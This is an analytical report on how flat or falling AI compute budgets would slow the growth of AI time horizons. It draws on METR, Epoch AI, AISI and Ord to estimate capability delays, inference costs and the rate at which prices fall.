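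The headroom would run out much sooner if the world's stock grew more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, finds that the compute in the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If the stock ends up growing at that rate, the two companies' share will grow by 60 per cent a year and reach 80 per cent in just under three years. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI capacity, measured in gigawatts, will slow from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Compute grows faster than power capacity, however, because newer chips do more work per watt. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's power capacity tripled while its compute quadrupled.

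Over three years, the growth path multiplies a developer's compute by 64, while a world stock that triples each year grows 27-fold. A developer that starts with 12 per cent of the total would end with 28 per cent, which is possible. But if the top five together start with 45 per cent and all follow the growth path, they would need 107 per cent of the world's compute, so a scenario can't put all five on that path unless the world builds chips faster.

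Headroom also costs money, so a developer may run out of money well before it runs out of headroom. Other users have committed much of their compute in long contracts, and a developer that wants it has to outbid them. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one xAI data centre and part of another. Chip rents rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is demand from Anthropic and OpenAI.

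Once the headroom is gone, leading developers can quadruple their compute only if the world's stock quadruples too. Epoch AI calculates that AI capex would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. If price-performance improved 1.3-fold a year, capex would have to triple every year. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly at that point, since even flat capex would keep adding chips for years.

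### Longer building times

In 2025 Epoch AI gave another reason to expect slower growth. It argued that investors would fund one expansion and see what it earned before deciding on the next, rather than risk hundreds of billions of dollars at once. Larger expansions take longer to complete, so investors would wait longer for each result. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time between planning a new AI model and releasing it.

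| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have an advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

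OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, which Epoch AI estimated was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected it around 2035 because the delays accumulate.

Spending sped up in 2026. OpenAI's compute spending was about $13 billion a year in mid-2025, so 2.2-fold growth would have taken it to about $29 billion by mid-2026, but the company planned to spend $50 billion that year. The hyperscalers also raised their combined spending plans, from just over $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in October, by Fitzgerald's count. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

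The estimate of building times has held up well, as a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. The mistake was to assume that investors would wait for each new site to pay off. They didn't need to, because products running on existing chips were already earning a lot. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

The argument may still apply to the next tenfold increase. At $13 billion per gigawatt, a rental budget of $50 billion pays for nearly 4 gigawatts, which would cost about $150 billion to build. A year later, a developer on the growth path would need data centres worth about $450 billion. That exceeds the level at which Epoch AI expected the industry to need new chip factories, which take four or five years to build even if revenue grows very fast.

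Long building times also delay the effects of a cut, since builders may still finish the sites they have begun. If the money comes back, idle chips can be restarted quickly, but new sites take another two years to build.

### Two earlier projections of when the money runs out

Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, written for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, asked how much AI investment the economy could support. Martens extrapolated the cost of the hardware behind the largest models to $500 billion per company in 2030. For five such companies, the total came to $2.5 trillion in 2030 and an impossible $250 trillion in 2035, or 160 per cent of world GDP. The paper also mistakenly gives the 2030 total as 7 per cent of world GDP. By its own figures, that total is 7 per cent of world investment and less than 2 per cent of world GDP.

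Martens considered $1 trillion of investment a "credible choke-point". If AI raised productivity by 3 per cent in the 90 per cent of the economy outside the digital sector, GDP would rise by 2.7 per cent. To earn back $1 trillion by capturing half of that gain, AI companies would need to sell to an economy of more than $70 trillion, roughly the size of all the advanced economies together. Productivity was growing at only about half the assumed rate.

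Two years after Martens wrote, AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year, and investment hasn't stopped at that level. Martens's calculation was too strict because it compared the whole investment with one year of gains, although higher productivity keeps producing gains in later years. Companies can also spend well ahead of any gains if they have profits from other businesses or willing lenders. Martens anticipated part of this, writing that fear of missing out and military rivalry between countries could push investment beyond what makes economic sense. The calculation is still useful for judging how much AI must eventually earn, but it can't predict the year investors will stop paying.

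*Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post by Nesov (2025), projects the cost of the largest AI training systems from recent growth. The system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 had about 24,000 chips. A site under construction for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 much better chips in 2026, giving it about 160 times the computing power. That is 3.55-fold growth a year. Spending accounts for 2.35-fold growth a year, and cheaper compute accounts for the rest. If the trend continued, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably couldn't happen unless AI had become far more capable by then.

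Nesov argued that when spending stops growing, growth in compute falls from 3.55-fold a year to about 1.4-fold, the rate from improving price-performance alone. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. At the 1.3-fold annual growth used for the three paths, it would take until about 2057. A commenter on the post objected that chip designers' profit margins would shrink in a slowdown, making compute cheaper. Someone estimated in reply that removing those margins would bring the date forward by less than three years.

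Nesov's slowdown is not due yet, and construction is slightly ahead of the projection. Abilene was to have about as much computing power as 1.1 million H100s, and the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the equivalent of 1.5 million. The $140 billion system of 2028 would need about 15 million. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028, so to stay on Nesov's trend, somebody would have to build a site four times as large by the end of that year. Nesov's forecast also applied only if AI had not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029. That condition looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic now have over $100 billion in combined annualized revenue.

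## Estimating how much slower capabilities would grow

After three years, a developer on the growth path has about 30 times as much compute as one on the flat path. The gap in capability is smaller, because each advance takes a multiple of the compute that the previous one took. To estimate that gap, a forecaster needs a measure of capability and a formula that relates it to compute.

The usual measure for AI that works on its own is the time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in March 2025. METR gives an AI more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks as fast as they can. It then fits a curve that shows how the AI's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per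 cent, so an AI with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The AI itself usually finishes several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR first found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period and 130.8 days since 2023. At the faster rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year.

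These doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the fast growth since 2023 may come from that easier stretch.

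### From compute to the time horizon

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published in November 2025, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker start from two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, a developer needs half the training compute for the same result. A × C is therefore a model's effective compute, and F is the function that converts it into a time horizon.

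The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ sets how much faster research goes with more experiments, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better. When both equal 1, doubling E doubles the yearly increase in A, and a constant E raises A by the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of its current level. To keep algorithms improving by a steady percentage, the developer then has to keep increasing E.

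If compute grows steadily for long enough, and the developer divides it between training and experiments in a fixed ratio, the two equations combine into

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Growth here means the natural logarithm (ln) of the yearly multiple, so fourfold growth is ln 4, or 1.39, and growth of 30 per cent is ln 1.3, or 0.26. The number γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent and algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454, so ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. Inside the brackets, the 1 stands for the direct effect of more training and λ/β for the indirect effect through better algorithms. An earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95, which would mean almost half of the growth in the horizon comes through algorithms.

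A forecaster doesn't need to know these numbers separately. Since both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady rates from 2018 to 2025, their ratio can stand in for the whole coefficient:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. This causal claim depends on the two equations. Seeing two steady trends isn't enough to prove it, because many things grew steadily in those years.

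### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used nearly the same methods for every model size in its family, so A stays fixed while C varies. If the equation is right, the horizon should rise with compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families.

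They estimated Qwen's horizons from scores on other tests and Llama's by running METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. This gave them 30 data points. After they allowed each combination of model family and test its own starting level, one shared slope explained about 91 per cent of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The line flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text relative to their size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same error, which raised R² to 0.949.

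The fit is good across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, but the researchers don't consider it decisive because it covers only two families and the trend still bends slightly. A curved version fits better, with an R² of 0.972, and in their forecast it increases the delay that a compute slowdown causes for one-week tasks from two years to seven. The test also provides no evidence about the second equation, because comparing models with the same algorithms can't reveal what makes algorithms improve.

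### The forecast, and why reliable AI is delayed most

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which its compute grows at close to the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. They assumed that price-performance would keep improving as before and that the growth rate of 2029–2030 would continue. Under these assumptions, AI would be able to do one-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend implied. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

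The delay is longer at 80 per cent reliability because AI reaches any given task length later at that level, so more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins. If growth halves on a certain date, each year of progress on the old trend takes two years from then on. A milestone that was one year away arrives a year late, and one that was five years away arrives five years late. Long tasks are delayed more than short ones for the same reason.

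This matters because many risk scenarios require AI that can do long tasks reliably. A slowdown may only slightly delay AI that succeeds at a one-day task half the time, but may add many years to the wait for AI that can run a month-long project without supervision.

### What has changed since the forecast

So far OpenAI has kept increasing its compute quickly, but its stalled revenue and smaller funding round make the later years of the plan less certain. If the slowdown starts before 2028, more milestones will come after it begins and the delays will be longer.

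Measured horizons have risen much faster than the old trend. GPT-5, which METR tested in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours late that year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. On the long-run trend, the leading horizon would still have been below 20 hours at the end of 2026. If it has doubled every 130.8 days since Opus 4.6, it will reach a month of work, about 167 hours, around the middle of 2027. OpenAI's planned slowdown would come too late to delay that, so the 2033 estimate is probably out of date, at least for AI that succeeds half the time.

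The horizon has also become difficult to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes fast progress, but also reports that it is getting harder to measure.

It is also unclear how far the faster trend extends beyond METR's kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can easily train AI on such problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Real jobs are messier, and METR's follow-up research found that AI did substantially worse when people judged its work as a whole.

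Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data on the work that OpenAI gives its own AI. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes. Naam finds that OpenAI's figure rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts. A scenario about AI that breaks into computers could reasonably start from METR's numbers, because hacking tasks often have a clear test of success, but a scenario about AI that replaces a company's researchers should start much lower.

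### Applying the formula to the flat and cut paths

Compute grows fourfold a year on the growth path and 1.3-fold on the flat path, so the ratio of the two growth rates is

ln 1.3 ÷ ln 4 = 0.26 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 0.19

The horizon therefore grows at about a fifth of its former rate, and each doubling takes 5.3 times as long. METR's doubling time of 130.8 days becomes about 23 months, and its long-run figure of 196.5 days becomes about 34 months. If price-performance improves by 49 per cent a year instead of 30, the 130.8 days become only 15 months.

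The formula gives an unrealistic result for the cut path. Compute falls to 0.65 times its starting level in the first year, and because the logarithm of 0.65 is negative, the formula predicts that the horizon shrinks by 45 per cent, for example from 16 hours to less than nine. But a developer that loses half its budget still has its trained AI models, even if it can't afford to run as many copies, and its researchers still have their knowledge.

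It is a mistake to apply a long-run formula to a sudden change. In the second equation, algorithms improve whenever researchers run any experiments, so algorithmic efficiency, A, keeps rising after a cut, but more slowly. The next AI model will have 35 per cent less training compute, but it will match the current one if algorithms have become 1.54 times as efficient by then. If they haven't, the developer can keep using the current model.

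For the same reason, the formula underestimates early growth on the flat path. When the budget freezes, the developer still has enough experimental compute to improve its algorithms quickly, and the percentage gains shrink only as ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this transition because it takes only months while compute is growing fast, but at 30 per cent growth it takes years.

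The table shows the effect on later horizons, measured in hours of skilled human work. It starts from a horizon of 16 hours and uses the 130.8-day doubling time for the growth path. The rows marked "with transition" apply the second equation directly, with λ set to 1 and λ/β to 0.95. The value of λ is a guess, and a lower value would make the transition even slower.

| Path | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
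|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 110 | 770 | 5,300 |
| Flat, long-run formula | 23 | 33 | 48 |
| Flat, with transition | 37 | 66 | 110 |
| Cut, with transition | 17 | 29 | 45 |

After three years on the growth path, the AI could do tasks that take a person more than two and a half years of full-time work. On the flat path, it could do tasks that take a person between one and three weeks. On the cut path, it loses about a year of progress at the start, and then the length of the tasks it can do grows again.

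### Does algorithmic progress need more compute?

All the figures for the flat and cut paths depend on the assumption that algorithms improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have recently improved 3.5-fold a year. If that rate continued whatever the budget, effective compute on the flat path would grow about 4.6-fold a year (1.3 × 3.5), compared with 14-fold on the growth path (4 × 3.5). The horizon would double every seven and a half months instead of every 23, and would be about 450 hours after three years.

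Even the recent rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the estimate of 3.5 runs from about 2 to 37, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The higher the true rate, the less a freeze in compute would matter, provided that algorithms can improve without more compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives the best evidence that they can't. Earlier research had found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the compute.

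They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. By extending these curves to the compute levels of 2023, they could explain a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. Measured in logarithms, 88 per cent of that gain came from two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data.

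If they are right, much of what looks like yearly progress in algorithms comes from using old inventions in ever larger training runs. That part of the gain would stop as soon as training runs stopped growing. After three years, the flat path would then be closer to 48 hours than to 110.

But the largest transformer in their experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the 88 per cent figure depends on extending the curves a very long way. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since.

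Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about research on a limited budget. Barnett listed 36 innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute went into developing each one. A team with only eight H100 chips, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, could have produced half of them. But among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. Compute on the flat path grows much more slowly, so a developer would gradually lose the ability to make discoveries of that kind.

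These findings are compatible, because Barnett counts inventions while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much each one helps. Researchers may find most new ideas with little compute but get most of the improvement from a few that work best in huge training runs. Experiments by Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, support this. In small language models, methods that help at any scale raised efficiency up to 3.5-fold, while methods designed for large scale made the smallest models worse. Sanderson and colleagues put the transformer in the second group and estimate from its original results that it raised efficiency 20- to 50-fold.

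A large developer on the flat path would be in a better position than these small-scale results suggest. It could still do some of the world's largest training runs, so it would keep all the gains that today's methods give at that size. It would miss the further gains from larger runs, and might never discover methods that look useless in small experiments.

One way to settle the dispute would be to track how much AI improves each year at several fixed training budgets. If it improves as much at small budgets as at large ones, algorithmic progress doesn't depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this comparison but leaves it for future work.

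METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's AI has improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI that helps with the research, but outsiders can't check this explanation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

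Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the result rules out the strongest claims about compute as a bottleneck, because extra research labour roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting one. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, or that many future gains will need larger training runs. Anthropic is also a poor test of the flat path because its spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, so its researchers had more chips as well as more help.

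For the flat path, a scenario should use a range of doubling times, from about eight months if algorithms can improve without more compute to about two years if they can't. The evidence better supports the slower end for improvements in basic training, where Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of scale directly. There is much less evidence either way for reinforcement learning.

### When AI does the research

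In their main equations, Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress depends on compute for experiments and not on labour. This rules out a software loop, where AI improves AI methods on existing chips and the better AI improves them further. With human researchers added, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff, which was growing 1.6-fold a year, can make up for only a small part of the missing compute.

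AI labour can grow much faster than a human workforce. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI may already let Anthropic's researchers work as if they were ten times faster. How much this would help on a flat budget depends on whether good researchers can make up for running fewer experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that if they can't, a shortage of compute could hold back even very capable AI researchers. AI researchers also need inference compute, which comes out of the same budget as the experiments. But if skilled AI can learn as much from far fewer experiments, progress on the flat path could be much faster than the formula predicts.

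## Working out what a dangerous capability costs to use

A time horizon describes what an AI can do when the tester spends freely. METR lets each AI keep working until more compute no longer raises its score, without trying to keep the cost down. When money is short, a risk scenario also needs to account for this cost, because it determines who can use a capability and how often.

### What extra inference buys

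An AI reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every token takes compute. Spending more on inference mostly means letting the AI use more tokens. It can use them on one long attempt, in which it plans, tests its work and fixes its mistakes, or on several attempts, one of which may succeed.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, or standard tests, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, a model could submit up to 999 answers. In one version of the experiment it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other it was told only that the answer had been saved.

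Larger budgets helped a lot with hacking, advanced mathematics, difficult exam questions and command-line work. They didn't help with medical questions, where every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra compute helps most when the AI can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25 per cent.

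Long tasks also need more tokens. For 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any AI had needed with the time a skilled person would take. When a task takes a person twice as long, the AI needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI's round figures imply a steeper rise, from millions of tokens for an hour's work to billions for a week's, so the exact relationship is uncertain. In one simulated cyberattack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no AI finished with a limit below 30 million tokens.

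The gains from using more inference compute usually flatten eventually. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that ten times the inference compute can improve results as much as three to ten times the training compute. According to the estimate, the benefit often runs out after a few hundredfold or a few thousandfold increase in inference compute. Better methods can raise that limit. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

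### Ord's argument about costs and copies

Ord asks what would happen if trained models stayed near the level of GPT-5, or improved only slowly, and developers got most new capability by using more inference on each run. The first AI systems to match people at a job might then cost more than human workers.

Suppose better training would produce an AI that does an hour of an engineer's work for $5. If a developer instead reaches the same level by using 100 times as much inference, the hour could cost up to $500. At $500, a company that pays its engineers $120 an hour would keep them. Governments could then watch demonstrations of human-level AI, and researchers could study its safety, before it had much effect on the economy.

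There would also be fewer copies. A developer can run a model on the same chips it used for training, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that those chips could run millions of copies at once. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1 per cent as many, so 2 million copies become 20,000. Or the developer could run all 2 million at a hundredth of the speed. Amodei expects AI to work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, so the slowed copies would work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed.

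A high price matters much less for a task that someone needs to do only once. If AI cost $500 an hour, nobody would use it to replace a million office workers, but a 20-hour break-in would cost only $10,000.

The outcome is very different if developers use a lot of inference during training. A developer can pay for a model to reason at length, keep the best answers, and train a new model to produce answers of that quality directly. Users of the new model then get the improvement without paying for the long reasoning each time. The developer can repeat this with the new model, and outsiders may not know how far the process has gone.

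Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that plays the board game Go. It played itself while searching many moves ahead, then learned to predict the moves the search favoured, which made its next searches better. Within three days it was beating the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. After 40 days it had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s, so training had made the system about as good as a top professional without search, and search added more than 2,000 points.

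Go has clear rules and a clear winner, which makes it easy to tell which moves to learn from. Programming, mathematics and many kinds of hacking offer similar feedback. Ord was far from sure that the method would work for language models in general, because it might stall early or need ever larger models.

### Have trained models stayed near GPT-5?

Ord's premise hasn't held in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had about five times GPT-5's time horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, but even the bottom of that range is more than twice GPT-5's horizon. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a news article relaying The Information's account of METR's latest results (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). METR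 may have stopped its GPT-5 test slightly too early, but paying for more tokens is unlikely to have extended GPT-5's horizon to a week.

AISI's hacking tests help to separate better models from bigger budgets. The table gives time horizons at 80 per cent reliability.

| | Limit of 2.5 million tokens | Limit of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| The best models by mid-2026 | 2 hours | 14 hours |

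The horizon of the best models grew from 40 minutes to 14 hours. With the same number of tokens, it became 3 to 3.5 times as long, and using 20 times the tokens multiplied it by another six or seven. The models themselves clearly improved, but heavier inference accounts for more than half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

The premise could still come true later if money runs short. A developer on the flat path can't keep scaling up its training runs, but a customer can pay for 100 times the inference on one important task. In a later essay, which he summarises in *Writing*, Ord finds that reinforcement learning benefits much less from extra compute than basic training or inference does. If he is right, trained models may improve slowly once training budgets stop growing, and the most impressive results will increasingly come from expensive individual inference runs.

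### What AI costs per hour of human work

Ord's December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* compares AI costs with wages by dividing the cost of an AI's attempt at a task by the number of hours a person would need for it. The costs come from a METR chart that shows how the time horizon of several AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) rises with spending.

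| | Cost per human hour at its cheapest or on shorter tasks | Cost per human hour near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350, on 90-minute tasks |
| Human software engineer | $120 | About $120 |

A person's hourly cost stays about the same as tasks get longer, but each AI's hourly cost rises sharply as tasks approach the longest it can do. Ord also found that AIs with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour even at their cheapest. He concluded that METR's trend partly reflects rising spending, and that practical use would fall further and further behind the trend.

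The comparison slightly favours AI, because an AI working at its 50 per cent time horizon fails half the time. If failures are obvious and each new attempt has the same chance of success, a buyer needs two attempts on average. A completed two-hour task would then cost about $480 with GPT-5 and $240 with the engineer. However, METR only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, and Ord suspects that the true costs were several times lower. He also had data on only a few models and calls the evidence moderate.

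AISI's token limits support part of his argument. For the best models of mid-2026, raising the time horizon from 2 hours to 14 took a token limit 20 times as high, so the limit per hour of human work rose from 1.25 million tokens to about 3.6 million. But with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid only about $10 for an average attempt at a hacking task and less than $60 for the most expensive. If a 14-hour task cost $60, that would be about $4 per hour of human work. This estimate is rough because the costs and the time horizons may come from different models, and the tasks are exercises with a clear goal.

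Epoch AI has priced a capability closer to real harm. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

For ordinary jobs, running the AI may be only a small part of the total cost. In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six leading models met the organisation's standard for an employee on its own work tasks, so a company that used them would also have to pay someone to check and correct the results. An attacker trying to get into a computer needs to do much less checking, because the program either gets in or doesn't.

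### Prices fall about 13-fold a year

Ord's figures describe the best AI at one moment, but the cost of a fixed level of performance falls quickly afterwards. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later it cost $0.0004, a drop of more than 700-fold.

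That was an unusually large drop. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), whose analysis starts in 2023, found that the price of a given score fell by an average of 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software tests, found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

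The price of using a capability falls fastest when the capability is new. It falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra, until competitors catch up.

Both findings can be true, because the cost of the best available performance may rise while the cost of any fixed performance falls. If o3's cost of $350 an hour had fallen 13-fold a year, it would have matched the engineer's $120 after five months. With a threefold annual decline, it would have taken almost a year. So the period Ord describes, when AI costs more than people, may be short for any particular task, though it can begin again each time AI becomes able to do a longer one.

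Long, messy tasks may not get cheaper at the same rate as exam questions. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that real work also involves retries, supporting software and a person who approves the result, and expected the cost of such work to fall much more slowly. That seems right for office work that needs supervision. A hacking task that a computer can check should follow the benchmark prices more closely, but neither price study measures this directly.

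### The wait until a capability fits a budget

If the cost falls by the same factor every year, the waiting time is

years = log(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly fall)

The formula comes from dividing the cost by the same factor each year. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, a $1 million task costs about $77,000 after one year, about $5,900 after two, and about $455 after three. It reaches $1,000 after log(1,000) ÷ log(13), or about 2.7 years. If the cost falls threefold a year, it takes 6.3 years to reach $1,000.

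The table gives the wait in years.

| Cost today ÷ budget | 13-fold yearly fall | 4.7-fold | Threefold | 1.3-fold (cheaper chips only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 17.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 26.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 35.1 |

An error in the cost matters less than an error in the rate. If the $1 million task really costs $3 million, the wait grows by about five months at the 13-fold rate and by a year at the threefold rate. Confusing the two rates changes the wait by more than three and a half years.

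The wait also depends on the capability's age. Suppose the cost of using a new capability falls at a rate that slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years and then stays there. The cost falls about 350-fold in those two years, and a thousandfold drop still takes about 2.7 years in total. But if the capability is already two years old and still costs 1,000 times the budget, the wait is 4.5 years.

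The wait starts when an AI can first do the task at any price. For a capability that doesn't exist yet, the total wait also includes the time until that first success, which is longer on the flat and cut paths. If the buyer's budget doubles every year while the cost falls 13-fold, the ratio of cost to budget falls 26-fold a year, and the wait for the $1 million task shortens to 2.1 years.

### Would prices fall more slowly if research money ran short?

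They probably would, but it is hard to tell by how much, because the 13-fold fall has several causes. If better chips make compute 1.3 times cheaper each year, the other causes must account for a factor of ten. These include better algorithms, small new models that match large old ones, more efficient use of the chips, and lower profit margins.

Some of this would continue after a research freeze. Competitors could undercut one another, and chips already in development would reach the market. Newer chips may also help AI agents more than their raw speed suggests. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. If that advantage persisted, chips alone could cut the cost of running an agent about 2.3-fold a year, and the $1 million task would fall to $1,000 in a little over eight years instead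 of 26.

Better algorithms and new small models depend more on research budgets. Roodman and Bye have rougher evidence that prices were already falling at a similar rate in late 2021, when developers spent a small fraction of what they spend now. Rapid price falls therefore don't seem to need today's level of spending. They may still need spending to grow, as it did throughout those years, but the price data aren't enough to tell. A developer short of money would also have a strong reason to assign its remaining researchers to cheaper inference, since that would cut its own bills.

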